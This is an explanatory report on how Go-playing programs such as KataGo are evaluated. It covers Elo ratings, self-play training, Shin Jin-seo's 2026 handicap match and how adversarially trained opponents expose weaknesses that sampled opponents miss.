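# Sampled and adversarial opponents in the evaluation of Go-playing AI

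## Go, Go programs and the two questions an evaluation can ask

Go is a two-player board game from East Asia with millions of players around the world. Computer programs have played it better than people since 2016, when AlphaGo, built by the company DeepMind, beat the top professional Lee Sedol four games to one. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, that specialists had expected to wait at least ten more years for play at that level.

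Evaluating a Go program usually means counting its wins against whatever opponents the evaluator has at hand, which may be earlier versions of the program, other programs or human players. These are sampled opponents, because nobody picks them with the program's weaknesses in mind. An evaluator can also choose or train an opponent solely to beat one particular program. That opponent is called an adversary, and the program, which stays fixed, is its victim. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained adversaries against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, and won more than 97% of games with an adversary that loses to amateurs.

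### The rules of the game

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a 19 by 19 grid, with Black going first. Once placed, a stone stays where it is unless it is captured. A group is a single stone or several stones of one colour connected along the lines, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and two touching stones there have six. When a player fills the last liberty of an opposing group, that player captures the group and removes all its stones from the board.

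A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it and dead if its owner cannot save it. The usual way to live is to enclose two separate empty points, called eyes. To capture the group, the attacker would have to fill both eyes, but the first stone played into one would have no liberties, so the attack fails. A group is pass-alive if it would survive even if its owner passed for the rest of the game. In the middle of a game, most groups are neither clearly alive nor clearly dead. Whether they survive depends on who moves next and how well, and judging this is a large part of skill at Go.

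Rule sets differ mainly in how they end and score the game. Tromp and Taylor (2014), in *The game of Go*, reduced the rules to ten short clauses that suit a computer. A player may pass instead of moving, and two passes in a row end the game. The rules use area scoring, in which each side gets one point for every stone it has on the board and one for every empty point that connects, through other empty points, only to its own colour. A "superko" rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of the whole board, because otherwise two players could capture and recapture the same stones for ever.

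Go uses komi and handicap stones to even out the sides. Komi is a fixed number of extra points given to White for moving second, and it usually includes a half point to prevent ties. Wang and colleagues used a komi of 6.5, so Black needs at least 184 of the 361 points to win when every point belongs to one of the players. When the players are unequal in strength, the weaker one takes Black and places several handicap stones before White's first move. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional given nine handicap stones would beat practically any opponent, human or machine.

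The treatment of dead stones will matter later. If a dead black stone is still inside White's territory when both sides pass, a literal count gives Black a point for it. The empty points around it then connect to both colours, so they count for nobody. Human players avoid this by agreeing which stones are dead and removing them before they count. Programs in a match must capture dead stones before passing, or the stones will be counted. Wang and colleagues softened the rule slightly by removing stones that lie within the other side's pass-alive groups. The British Go Association's *Comparison of Some Go Rules* notes that people seldom play by the Tromp-Taylor rules. KataGo does play by them. It trained on a mix of many rule sets, and Wang and colleagues' modified version made up the largest share.

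### How a program chooses a move

Since the 1950s, most game-playing programs have combined a search that looks ahead with an evaluation function that scores each position. The classical search tried every move because, as Plaat explains, a harmless-looking move may hide a deep attack. Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions, too many for exhaustive search. In 2006 researchers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising lines and deliberately leaves others out. It could therefore miss a hidden attack, but it played Go much better.

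The modern design adds a neural network to this search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described it under the name AlphaZero, and KataGo follows it closely. The network takes a board position and produces two outputs. Its policy head gives each possible move a probability, which is high for moves that look good before any search. Its value head estimates the chance of winning from that position.

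The search then grows a tree of future positions, starting from the one on the board. In each round the program walks down the tree, move by move, until it steps into a position that the tree does not yet contain. It adds that position, asks the network for a value, and works the value into the average of every position along the path. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives KataGo's rule for choosing a move c at each step of the walk. The program takes the move with the highest

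V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

where V(c) is the average value found so far beyond the move, P(c) is the policy head's probability for it, N(c) counts the earlier rounds that went through it, and N is the total of those counts over all the moves available at that point. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that the policy head likes and the search has neglected.

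An invented example shows the balance, with values running from 0 to 1 and 100 rounds already played. Move A has an average of 0.55, a policy probability of 60% and 80 rounds, which give it a score of 0.63. Move B has a lower average of 0.50, a probability of 30% and 19 rounds, and scores about 0.67. Move C has a probability of 2% and a single round, valued at 0.40, and scores 0.51. The next round goes to B because it has the highest score. When the rounds run out, the program favours the move that received the most of them.

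On the opponent's turns, the program applies the same rule from the other side and predicts the replies with its own network. Its search therefore assumes an opponent that evaluates positions as the program does. Search can correct an initial error if a few more moves lead to positions that the network evaluates correctly, but if the network gets those positions wrong too, averaging over more of them repeats the error.

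Researchers usually measure how much a program searches in visits, the number of positions it examines before each move. With a single visit, the program looks only at the current board and plays directly from the policy head, which researchers call playing with "no search". Wang and colleagues estimated that the KataGo network they attacked plays like a weak professional without search, ranks among the world's top 500 players with 8 visits, and surpasses every human with more than 128. They based these estimates largely on games between programs, so the exact thresholds are uncertain, but the program is clearly superhuman at the thousands of visits common in their tests.

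### Learning from self-play

Nobody shows an AlphaZero-style program how to play. Its network begins with random weights, and the program plays both sides of game after game, searching before each move. Every finished game yields training data for both heads. The policy head learns to predict the moves that the search settled on, and the value head learns to predict who won. In the notation of Silver and colleagues, training reduces the quantity

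(z − v)² − π · log p

(plus a small penalty on large weights), where z is the result of the game, v is the value head's prediction of it, π is the search's distribution over moves and p is the policy head's. Searching with a network generally gives better moves than the network alone, so the policy head has something better to imitate. As the policy head improves, so does the search that uses it, and the cycle repeats.

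KataGo adds refinements that reduce the computation this requires. It runs a full search on only a quarter of its turns and learns its moves from those, which leaves computing time for more games. Extra outputs predict the final score and the eventual owner of each point, so the network can also learn from a lost game which part of the board it misjudged. Random noise with a weight of 25% in the policy probabilities at the root of the search helps the program find moves it would otherwise ignore. In Wu's original run, a new version of the network replaced the current one only if it won at least 100 of 200 test games against it. The opponent was always the program itself, either the same version or a recent one.

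### KataGo

David Wu wrote KataGo while working at the trading firm Jane Street. His first aim was to train a strong Go program with less computation. In 2019 KataGo trained for 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors and played 4.2 million games against itself. It surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, using about a fiftieth of the computation. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30.

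Wu published the code, the networks and the training data. KataGo's documentation describes three training runs on private or sponsored machines, after which training moved in November 2020 to a public run on volunteers' computers. By the autumn of 2026 the project had 1,520 contributors, about 106 million training games and 958 published networks, and it had just switched to transformer networks. Each published network is a checkpoint, a version saved at one moment of training. Anyone can download an old checkpoint and test the same program that someone else tested years before.

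Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be hard to exploit. It was the strongest Go program available to the public, and training the checkpoint they attacked had taken the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on a single V100, a data-centre processor. Enthusiasts and professionals had practised against it and analysed games with it since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, no one had exploited the weaknesses they went on to find. Breaking a neglected hobby program would have been weak evidence about AI systems in general. Because KataGo was openly released, they could also run it on any position and train against a sequence of its checkpoints, from weak to strong.

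### Two questions

One question about a program like this is how often it beats the opponents its evaluators tried. In a typical result from Wu's paper, KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo with both sides limited to the same amount of search. Programmers rank their work by Elo ratings, which are calculated from results like this. A program's sampled score is its average result over a pool of sampled opponents.

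The second question is whether any opponent using a reasonable amount of computing can reliably beat the program. This calls for a worst-case score, the result against whichever opponent in a stated set does best. The limit on computing is necessary because perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go, so every program has weaknesses that an opponent with unlimited resources would find. One could also beat KataGo by training a better KataGo for longer or by letting a copy search more deeply, but this would show only that more computing makes a program stronger. Wang and colleagues therefore report how much computing an adversary took to train and run alongside how often it wins. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), which later tested KataGo's defences, adds that a robust program should not lose through blunders that a person would easily avoid.

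Another thousand games against the same pool give a more precise estimate of how often a program beats opponents like those in the pool. They may not help show whether some opponent can reliably beat the program, because that opponent need not be in the pool. A single adversary that wins most of its games shows that such an opponent exists, even if it took little compute to train, but it hardly changes the program's expected win rate if nobody else plays that way.

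In Go there were good reasons to expect the answers to agree anyway. One side's gain is the other's loss, so a program that learns by self-play trains entirely against an opponent that benefits from its mistakes. It should already have found and fixed any weakness that is easy to find. It also does not have to give up ordinary strength to become harder to exploit, a trade-off that Tseng and colleagues count among the obstacles in many fields outside games. An attacker has fewer options in Go than in image classification, where every pixel can be altered slightly, because a Go player can only put one stone on one of at most 361 points, or pass. Finally, the programs' average play is so far above the human level that one would expect even their weaker games to be good enough against an opponent whom amateurs can beat.

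Theory lent this some support, because certain idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, a way of playing that no opponent can exploit. But the proofs do not cover a real training run, which stops long before it has explored the whole game. The checkpoint that Wang and colleagues attacked had learned from about 57 million games, a tiny fraction of all possible games. In positions that did not occur in those games, it depends on how well its network generalises.

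## How the strength of a Go program is measured

An Elo rating sums up a player's strength in a single number. The difference between two players' numbers predicts how often one beats the other. If A has the rating R_A and B has the rating R_B, the prediction is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points raises the stronger player's chance to 64%, 200 points to 76%, 400 points to 91% and 800 points to 99%.

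The same formula can be inverted to calculate a rating gap from a match result. The gap is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of wins divided by losses. KataGo won 239 games and lost 161 against ELF OpenGo, a ratio of 1.48. The logarithm of that ratio is 0.17, so the gap is 69 points. Wu reports the same figure with a margin of 36 points either way, so the gap between two programs of similar strength is still quite uncertain even after 400 games.

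The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change its predictions. A rating therefore cannot be compared with human strength until someone calibrates the scale against a human player.

### Fitting ratings to a pool of games

In a large pool, most pairs of players may never have met. The usual method gives every player a trial rating, uses the formula to calculate the probability of each recorded result, and multiplies these probabilities together. It then adjusts the ratings until the product is as large as possible. A Bayesian version adds a mild starting assumption about the ratings, which keeps the rating finite for a player that has won or lost every game.

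Suppose A wins 75 of 100 games against B, and B wins 75 of 100 against C. The best-fitting Elo ratings put A 191 points above B and B 191 points above C. A is therefore 382 points above C, which predicts that A will beat C in 90% of games, even though the two have never played. This prediction assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that A's advantage over B and B's advantage over C add up to A's advantage over C.

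Wu fitted ratings in this way to compare KataGo with Leela Zero, another open-source program. He took roughly every fifth network from Leela Zero's training history. To establish a benchmark, he had each pair of networks fewer than 35 versions apart play about 45 games. Versions of KataGo then played randomly drawn Leela Zero networks. The chance of drawing a given opponent was proportional to p(1 − p), where p was KataGo's probability of winning according to the ratings so far. This product is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.01 when one side should win 99% of the time, so an evenly matched opponent was about 25 times as likely to be drawn.

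The final ratings were based on about 21,000 games. The pairing rule saves computation because a predictable result hardly changes the ratings. It also means that a program rarely plays an opponent rated far below it, so it has little chance to lose to one.

### Earlier checkpoints

The easiest opponent to obtain for a program in training is its own previous version. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind tested new networks this way in AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games. After every 1,000 training steps, a new network played 400 games against the current one and replaced it if it won at least 55%. That threshold corresponds to a lead of 35 Elo points, and a network as strong as the current one would reach it by luck about one time in forty. KataGo's original run required 100 wins in 200 games, which an equally strong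 network manages slightly more than half the time. AlphaZero dropped the test and used each new network immediately.

Tian and colleagues rated ELF OpenGo by adding up the gaps in strength between successive networks, but warned that this inflates the rating. The total rises whenever a network beats the one just before it, even if the newer network does worse against older ones. It also depends on how many networks the researchers compare, and rose faster when they compared one every 25,000 training steps instead of every 50,000. A different rating, based on a tournament among all the saved networks, showed a loss of skill between steps 300,000 and 400,000 that the summed gaps did not show.

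KataGo's public run reduces this problem by mixing its opponents. Volunteers' computers play rating games alongside the training games, and had played almost two million rating games by April 2026. KataGo's website says that these games involve a variety of networks "to avoid rock-paper-scissors", but that ratings may still be mildly inflated because the networks play only each other. Both sides get the same number of visits, usually several hundred, so a large, slow network gets more computing time than a small one. The site suggests that doubling a network's speed may be worth 150 to 250 rating points, so the order of two networks could change if they had equal time.

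The site also lists a "strongest confidently-rated network". In *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, a discussion with ez4u on a Go players' forum, Wu, under the user name lightvector, explained how the site chooses it. The site excludes networks whose ratings are still very uncertain, then picks the one with the highest rating after subtracting two standard deviations, so that a few lucky games cannot put a new network on top. The network under discussion had a rating of about 13,227. When Wang and colleagues wrote their paper, the best human had a rating of 3,845 on goratings.org, a site that rates professionals. The two ratings are not directly comparable because no humans play in KataGo's rating games.

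### Other programs

Games against other programs test whether an improvement matters outside the family of networks that produced it. Leela Zero was a natural opponent in spring 2018, when it was the strongest open-source Go program. Its developers had released the code without a trained network, and Plaat notes that volunteers computed the weights together. Tian and colleagues played an early version of ELF OpenGo against it, with 50 seconds per move for each side, and ELF OpenGo won 980 games and lost 18. By the formula, this is a gap of about 700 points.

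Match results can depend on what the evaluators hold equal. Wu also ran two matches between KataGo and ELF OpenGo at equal time. KataGo won 246 of 400 games at 9 seconds per move and 254 at 7.5 seconds, which put it 81 and 96 points ahead, compared with 69 at equal visits. These differences are within the margins of error, and the agreement shows that KataGo's lead did not depend on one way of limiting the search.

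DeepMind had no outside opponent of similar strength for AlphaZero, so it tested the program against AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, which corresponds to a lead of about 70 Elo points.

The programs in this pool have much in common. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo all follow the AlphaZero design and learned from self-play. Wu mentions that some of Leela Zero's training data came from games by ELF OpenGo's networks. If this kind of self-play leaves every program with the same weakness, games between them are unlikely to expose it.

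### Human players

The first professional AlphaGo beat was Fan Hui, who held the second-lowest of the nine professional ranks. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol 4–1. Lee won the fourth game, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. In 2017 AlphaGo won all three of its games against the Chinese professional Ke Jie, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报.

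These matches settled who was stronger, but they are too short to give precise ratings. The formula converts a 4–1 score into a lead of 240 points. If Lee had won one more game, the lead would have been 70 points, and if he had won none, the formula would have given no finite answer.

The largest test of this kind relevant to the programs in this report is ELF OpenGo's. Tian and colleagues recruited four professionals, Kim Ji-seok, Shin Jin-seo, Park Yeonghun and Choi Cheolhan, then ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world. Each played five games for a fee, with a substantial bonus for winning. The humans had no time limit. ELF OpenGo took under 50 seconds per move, enough for about 80,000 rounds of search on one graphics processor, and did not search during its opponents' turns. It won all 20 games, most of which lasted three to four hours and the longest more than six.

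In several games, the program's estimate of its chances of winning dropped suddenly. Tian and colleagues attribute this to weaknesses such as its handling of ladders, long chases across the board in which one side threatens to capture on every move. The professionals gained an advantage from these mistakes and then lost it. A count of wins doesn't show these setbacks, which may be the most useful part of the match for someone looking for weaknesses.

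### Placing KataGo on the human scale

KataGo had not played a comparable match against top professionals when Wang and colleagues attacked it. To express its strength in human terms, they built a chain of comparisons from ELF OpenGo's 20 wins to the KataGo checkpoint they had attacked, which the table calls the "attacked network". The "original network" is the strongest one from Wu's paper. A playout is one round of search and adds roughly one visit.

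| Player | Where the number comes from | Rating | Is transitivity assumed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELF OpenGo, early version, 80,000 visits | Assumed to win at least 90% of games against the top human, rated 3,845 | 4,245 or more | Yes: a record against four players stands for strength against any human |
| ELF OpenGo, final version, 80,000 visits | About 150 points better than the early version in games between programs | 4,395 or more | Yes: a gap between programs is added to a human rating |
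| Original network, 80,000 visits | Slightly ahead of ELF OpenGo at 1,600 visits, and treated as its equal at 80,000 | 4,395 or more | Yes: the gap must also stay the same at other amounts of search |
| Original network, 1,600 visits | 834 points weaker, extrapolated from games among KataGo networks | 3,561 | Yes: gaps between networks add up across amounts of search |
| Attacked network, no search | Won 27 of 3,200 games against the original network at 1,600 visits, a gap of 823 points | 2,738 | Yes: a gap between programs again moves a human rating |
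| Attacked network, 8 playouts | 325 points better than without search | 3,063 | Yes, for the same reason |
| Attacked network, 512 playouts | 1,762 points better than without search | 4,500 | Yes, for the same reason |

A program rated 2,738 plays at the level of a weak professional, and one rated 3,063 would rank among the world's top 500 players. The program's rating of 4,500 at 512 playouts is more than 600 points above the best human's. That human would win about one game in 44 against it on even terms, according to the rating formula.

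The chain starts from an assumption. Wang and colleagues point out that 20 wins without a loss would support a win rate of only about 83% with the usual confidence. They add that the four opponents' high ranks make the 90% more plausible, and one of the four, Shin, had since become world number one. The 27 wins are a direct measurement, but there are few of them, so chance alone could move the gap by around 70 points. (The simple formula gives 828 points for this result instead of 823, a difference too small to matter.)

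The value of extra search affects the ratings more. Going from 1,600 to 80,000 visits multiplies the search by 50, so the 834 points amount to about 148 per doubling. Tian and colleagues measured about 200 points per doubling for ELF OpenGo. At that rate, the attacked network would be rated about 2,440 without search and about 4,200 at 512 playouts. The rating at 512 playouts is still well above any human's, so an error of this size would change the individual ratings but not the conclusion that KataGo is superhuman.

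Some outside evidence also supports the lower end of the chain. Copies of a slightly weaker KataGo checkpoint played without search on KGS, an online Go server, and their ranks put them at about the level of a top-100 European player. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero's network without search at 3,055 Elo, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui. These ratings use a different Elo scale, but they make it plausible that a good network without search plays at a professional level.

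Wang and colleagues also show how far such a chain can go wrong. They tried to rate a copy of AlphaZero that another team had attacked. This copy searched 800 positions per move and had never played a human or KataGo. Linking it to humans through Pachi, an older Go program, gave a rating of 3,813 with one setting of Pachi and 3,419 with another. Linking it through GnuGo, which is older and weaker than Pachi, gave 3,174. A link through several versions of AlphaGo placed it slightly above Lee Sedol.

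The highest and lowest of the three numerical estimates are 639 points apart. A player with the highest rating would win over 97% of games against a player with the lowest. One reason for the spread is that the programs in the middle of these chains differ enormously in strength, and a gap of 1,800 points or more is hard to measure accurately when the weaker side almost never wins. The chain for KataGo has smaller gaps between programs and a stronger starting point, but its ratings would be meaningless if strength at this level were not transitive.

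### Shin Jin-seo's match in July 2026

In July 2026, Shin, the world number one, played three games against KataGo in Seoul, a direct test of the program against a top human. The Korea Baduk Association organised the series to mark ten years since Lee Sedol's match. Shin received two handicap stones, a head start worth about 18 points of territory. Son, who reported on the first game, quotes Shin as saying he chose two stones because he thought a human could not beat the program without a handicap, and that three would have given him the advantage. According to The Korea Times, many experts would have considered a single win for Shin a success, and some analysts thought that even six stones might be necessary.

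The time limits favoured the human. According to 羊城晚报, Shin had five hours and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating during his turns. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that KataGo could examine about 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. That is about a third of the search that ELF OpenGo used in 2018, but far more than the 512 playouts in the rating chain.

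| Date | Winner | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo | Shin resigned | 245 |
| 19 July | Shin | 4.5 points | 290 |
| 21 July | Shin | 11.5 points | 221 |

Shin had studied KataGo for months. In practice games he had never beaten a program of similar strength with a two-stone handicap, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. He planned to avoid fights and protect his head start. In the first game, KataGo's second move was an unusual approach to one of his corners. Shin estimated afterwards that the move lost the program about a point, but it led to a game outside everything he had prepared over the previous month. He later lost a fight on the lower side of the board and resigned with almost two hours left on his clock.

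In the second game, Shin led KataGo into a long standard opening sequence that professionals know from studying with programs, and played his part from memory. After 53 moves and about five minutes, roughly a quarter of the board was settled, which left less room for the complications in which a program's calculation matters most. At move 102 he abandoned his plan to limit complications, cut a large white group in the centre in two, and won the fight that followed. In the third game KataGo opened differently. Shin built up territory patiently, and the programs that followed the game never estimated his chance of winning at less than 95%.

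These reports describe prepared openings, careful defence of a lead and one fight in the centre, all part of ordinary strong play. None describes a cyclic attack, in which a player captures a ring of stones. Wang and colleagues' adversary used this strategy to beat KataGo.

The match therefore gives some evidence of the distance between KataGo and the best human, measured in handicap stones. Three games without a handicap would probably have ended in three losses and shown little new. With two stones the outcome was uncertain, so each game was more informative, as in Wu's rating games when he favoured even matches. But there were only three games, and a player with a one-in-four chance of winning each would still win at least two of them in about one series in six. Shin himself said that he could not claim with confidence to beat KataGo consistently with two stones.

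KataGo started each handicap game far behind and had to catch up, whereas both sides start level in the rating chain's games. Shin thought it failed to take desperate risks when it was losing. If so, the result partly reflects how well KataGo plays from behind. There is also no standard way to convert a 2–1 result at a two-stone handicap into an Elo gap for even games.

Shin had months to study KataGo and changed his opening after it beat him, so he also did not face it as a randomly chosen strong player would. Wang and colleagues warn that KGS ranks have the same problem, because people on the server can play a bot repeatedly and adjust to it while the bot stays the same. They compare this to an adversarial attack, and note that people can do it with full access to KataGo's code and weights. Their own adversary had only gray-box access, which let it run KataGo's network on any position but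 not see the weights. A bot's record against humans therefore includes both games against people who just wanted to play and games against people looking for its weaknesses, so even a human pool is not purely sampled.

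## What a rating cannot show

A rating condenses a program's results against many opponents into one number, and a single terrible result may hardly move it. Let w(o) be the program's expected win rate against an opponent o, and let D(o) be the probability that the evaluator picks that opponent. The sampled score is the expected win rate over the distribution D:

sampled score = Σ D(o) × w(o)

The sum runs over every opponent in the pool. For the worst-case score, the evaluator specifies a set O of allowed opponents and takes the lowest win rate against any of them:

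worst-case score = min w(o), for o in O

The evaluator has to choose D and O. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) points out that even a plain average over opponents amounts to assuming that every opponent is equally likely to turn up. The definition of O should include the limit on computing. For example, O might include every opponent that someone could train with a tenth of the program's own computing.

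Suppose a program faces 1,000 equally likely opponents. It beats 999 of them in 99% of games and the last one in 3%. Its sampled score is (999 × 0.99 + 0.03) / 1,000, or 98.9%, and its worst-case score is 3%. The average would be 99% without the last opponent. If all the opponents had the same rating, including the last one would lower the program's rating by 16 Elo points, which is less than half the margin of error in Wu's 400-game match between KataGo and ELF OpenGo.

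The 98.9% win rate is still correct if opponents are drawn at random from this pool. But the mix of opponents may change once people hear about the weakness. If half of the program's games are against the last opponent, it will win only 51% of its games overall, even though the program has not changed.

### Too few games, or the wrong opponents

The dangerous opponent in this example has a 67% chance of never appearing in 400 randomly drawn games, but only a 5% chance of never appearing in 3,000. An evaluator can therefore reduce this kind of error as far as necessary by running more games.

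The same reasoning limits what an unbeaten record can show. A program with a true loss rate of q wins n independent games in a row with probability (1 − q)^n. The usual two-sided 95% interval, which Wang and colleagues use under its technical name of Clopper-Pearson interval, excludes every q for which this probability is below 2.5%. Setting (1 − q)^n equal to 0.025 gives the upper limit on the loss rate:

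q = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For ELF OpenGo's 20 wins against professionals, the limit is 16.8%, which gives the 83% in the rating chain. After 100 straight wins the limit would be 3.6%, and after 1,000 it would be 0.37%. The formula also assumes that each game is an independent draw from D. ELF OpenGo played its 20 games against only four people, so the results are weaker evidence of how it would do against another professional than wins against 20 different people would be.

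*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) measured how many runs random testing needs when failures are rare. To be reasonably confident that a program fails less often than once in a million runs, a tester needs at least a million runs. The paper compared random testing with a directed search on two simulated tasks. In one, a program drives a car around randomly generated tracks and fails if it hits a wall. In the other, a program controls a humanoid body and fails if the body falls over.

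The directed search uses a second network to predict how likely the program is to fail from a given starting situation. The finished program fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so Uesato and colleagues trained the predictor on failures from earlier in the program's training. The search draws many random starting situations, runs the program only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the program fails.

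Random testing typically took about 1,000 runs to produce a crash in the driving task, while the directed search took 5. In the humanoid task, random testing took 110,000 runs and the directed search took 33. Across five trained programs per task, the directed search reduced the number of runs by a median factor of 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid. The humanoid search took 6 minutes instead of 77 hours, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

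Random testing also failed to tell reliable programs from unreliable ones. Uesato and colleagues took 50 versions of the humanoid program from different points in its training and tried to find the most reliable. After 500,000 random runs, more than the training had taken, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so random testing gave no way to choose among them. Using the directed method, the researchers picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one they picked by random testing.

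A directed search can also estimate the sampled score if the evaluator corrects for its bias. If a situation comes up 50 times as often in the search as it would under D, each failure there counts as one fiftieth of a failure. With this correction, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 runs to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, while random sampling needed 510,000.

The method relies on the finished program failing in ways that resemble its earlier failures. It also stays inside D, because Uesato and colleagues restricted it to situations from the distribution that the programs had trained on. Random testing would eventually have found the same failures, so the directed search makes up for playing too few games but would not help with an opponent that is missing from the pool.

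For a missing opponent, D(o) is zero, so the sampled score is the same whether the program wins all its games against that opponent or none. If the pool in the example contained only the 999 harmless opponents, more games would bring the estimate closer to 99% and shrink the margin of error towards zero, but the program would still lose 97% of its games against the missing opponent. The margin of error reflects only the chance variation from sampling within the pool. The same is true of KataGo's rating games, however many its networks play against each other.

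### One number per player

Even if the dangerous opponent joins the pool, a single rating per player may not reveal it. Suppose A beats B in 90% of games, B beats C in 90%, and C beats A in 90%. Each player wins half of its games overall. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, prove that the best-fitting Elo ratings reproduce each player's total number of wins if every pair plays equally often. Equal ratings do that here, so Elo gives all three players the same rating and predicts 50% for every pairing, just as it would if they were evenly matched.

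In *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018), Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues had already observed a ring like this among three real Go programs: a version of AlphaGo that used its value network, a version that used its policy network, and the program Zen. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to the results of these three programs and five more versions of AlphaGo, then compared the Elo predictions with those of an extended rating system.

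| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo's prediction | Extended system's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value) against AlphaGo (policy) | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo (policy) against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (value) | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo gives the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. The extended system gives the right winner in all three, but its closer fit is not surprising because it uses three numbers for each of the eight programs, or 24 numbers for 28 pairings. The ring is the useful part of the result because it shows that non-transitivity occurred among strong Go programs before anyone trained an adversary.

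The extension splits every result into a part that ratings can explain and a part that they cannot. It first converts win rates into log-odds, the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses. Log-odds are zero for an even match and change sign when the players swap places. Elo treats them as advantages that add up, so A's log-odds against B plus B's log-odds against C should equal A's log-odds against C.

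In the earlier example, A beats B in 75% of games and B beats C in 75%. If A and C split their games evenly, averaging each player's log-odds over all three players, with zero for a player against itself, gives ratings of 0.37 for A, 0 for B and −0.37 for C. The differences between these ratings form the transitive part of the log-odds, and the remainder is the cyclic part.

| Pairing | Win rate of the first player | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
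|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 75% | 1.10 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| B against C | 75% | 1.10 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| C against A | 50% | 0 | −0.73 | 0.73 |

The cyclic part is a ring in which each player has the same advantage over the next. With the transitive part alone, A would beat B in 59% of games and C in 68%, and an Elo fit gives nearly the same figures. Balduzzi and colleagues' system keeps the ratings and approximates the cyclic part by giving each player two more numbers, x and y. When player 1 meets player 2, it adds x₁y₂ − y₁x₂ to the difference between their ratings. This term can favour each player in a ring over the next, which single ratings cannot do.

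Elo can also put players in the wrong order when there is no cycle. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a player who narrowly beats everyone and a second player who narrowly loses to the first but easily beats a third. Say the first player beats each of the others in 55% of games, and the second beats the third in 95%. The second player then has more wins in total, so its Elo rating is 77 points above the first player's. That gap predicts that the second player will win 61% of their games, but it wins only 45%.

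Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player a consistency as well as a strength. The difference in strength is multiplied by both players' consistencies, so it matters more between players who reliably beat weaker opponents. They hid a fifth of the results in a collection of games and predicted them from the rest. Their method was more accurate than Elo overall, most clearly in games with many cycles.

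Ratings also depend on how many similar opponents the pool contains. Balduzzi and colleagues take three players in a ring, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 99% of games, and add an exact copy of C. B now has two opponents that it almost always beats and A has two that it almost always loses to, so on average B wins 66% of its games and A only 34%, although neither has changed. A pool of networks from one training run may have a milder form of this problem, because networks saved close together are likely to have similar strengths and weaknesses.

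Balduzzi and colleagues' solution, Nash averaging, uses a second game to choose the opponents' weights. Two imaginary managers each pick a mixture of programs from the pool, trying to beat the other's mixture on average. In equilibrium, neither can do better by changing the mixture. If several equilibria exist, the method takes the one that spreads its weight most evenly. A program's score is its average log-odds against the equilibrium mixture.

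In the ring of three, the equilibrium gives each player a weight of one third. If C is copied, C and its copy share that third, and every player still scores zero. If one program beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and each of the others is scored only on its results against that program. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) confirms that copies cannot distort Nash averaging but can distort the extended Elo system.

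Nash averaging reacts strongly to an adversary. If the pool consists of KataGo, an adversary that beats it and an amateur who beats the adversary, all three score zero, because each loses to one of the others. These scores reflect the fact that KataGo can be beaten, but they make it look no stronger than the amateur. Balduzzi and colleagues saw a similar effect when they scored 20 players on 54 Atari video games. A human tied for first with the best programs, because the equilibrium put its weight on games that were hard for those programs.

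These methods make better use of the results in the pool, but they cannot supply results that nobody has recorded. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that Nash averaging is only as good as its data. Before 2022, the data would have included no adversary for it to weight.

### Why the two scores were expected to agree

An evaluator could still rely on a sampled score if strong programs had no serious weaknesses left. Two arguments supported that assumption, a theoretical one based on how programs learn from self-play and a more empirical one based on what games like Go look like at high levels of play.

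The convergence proofs for idealised self-play go back to fictitious play, a procedure the mathematician George Brown published in 1951. In each round, both players choose the strategy that scores highest against the average of the other's earlier choices. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, these averages converge to an equilibrium. Wang and colleagues cite this result and a 2015 extension.

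Rock-paper-scissors shows why the average matters. A player who responds only to the opponent's latest choice will cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever. If the player responds to the average of all past choices instead, they will gradually approach an even mix of the three, which is the equilibrium.

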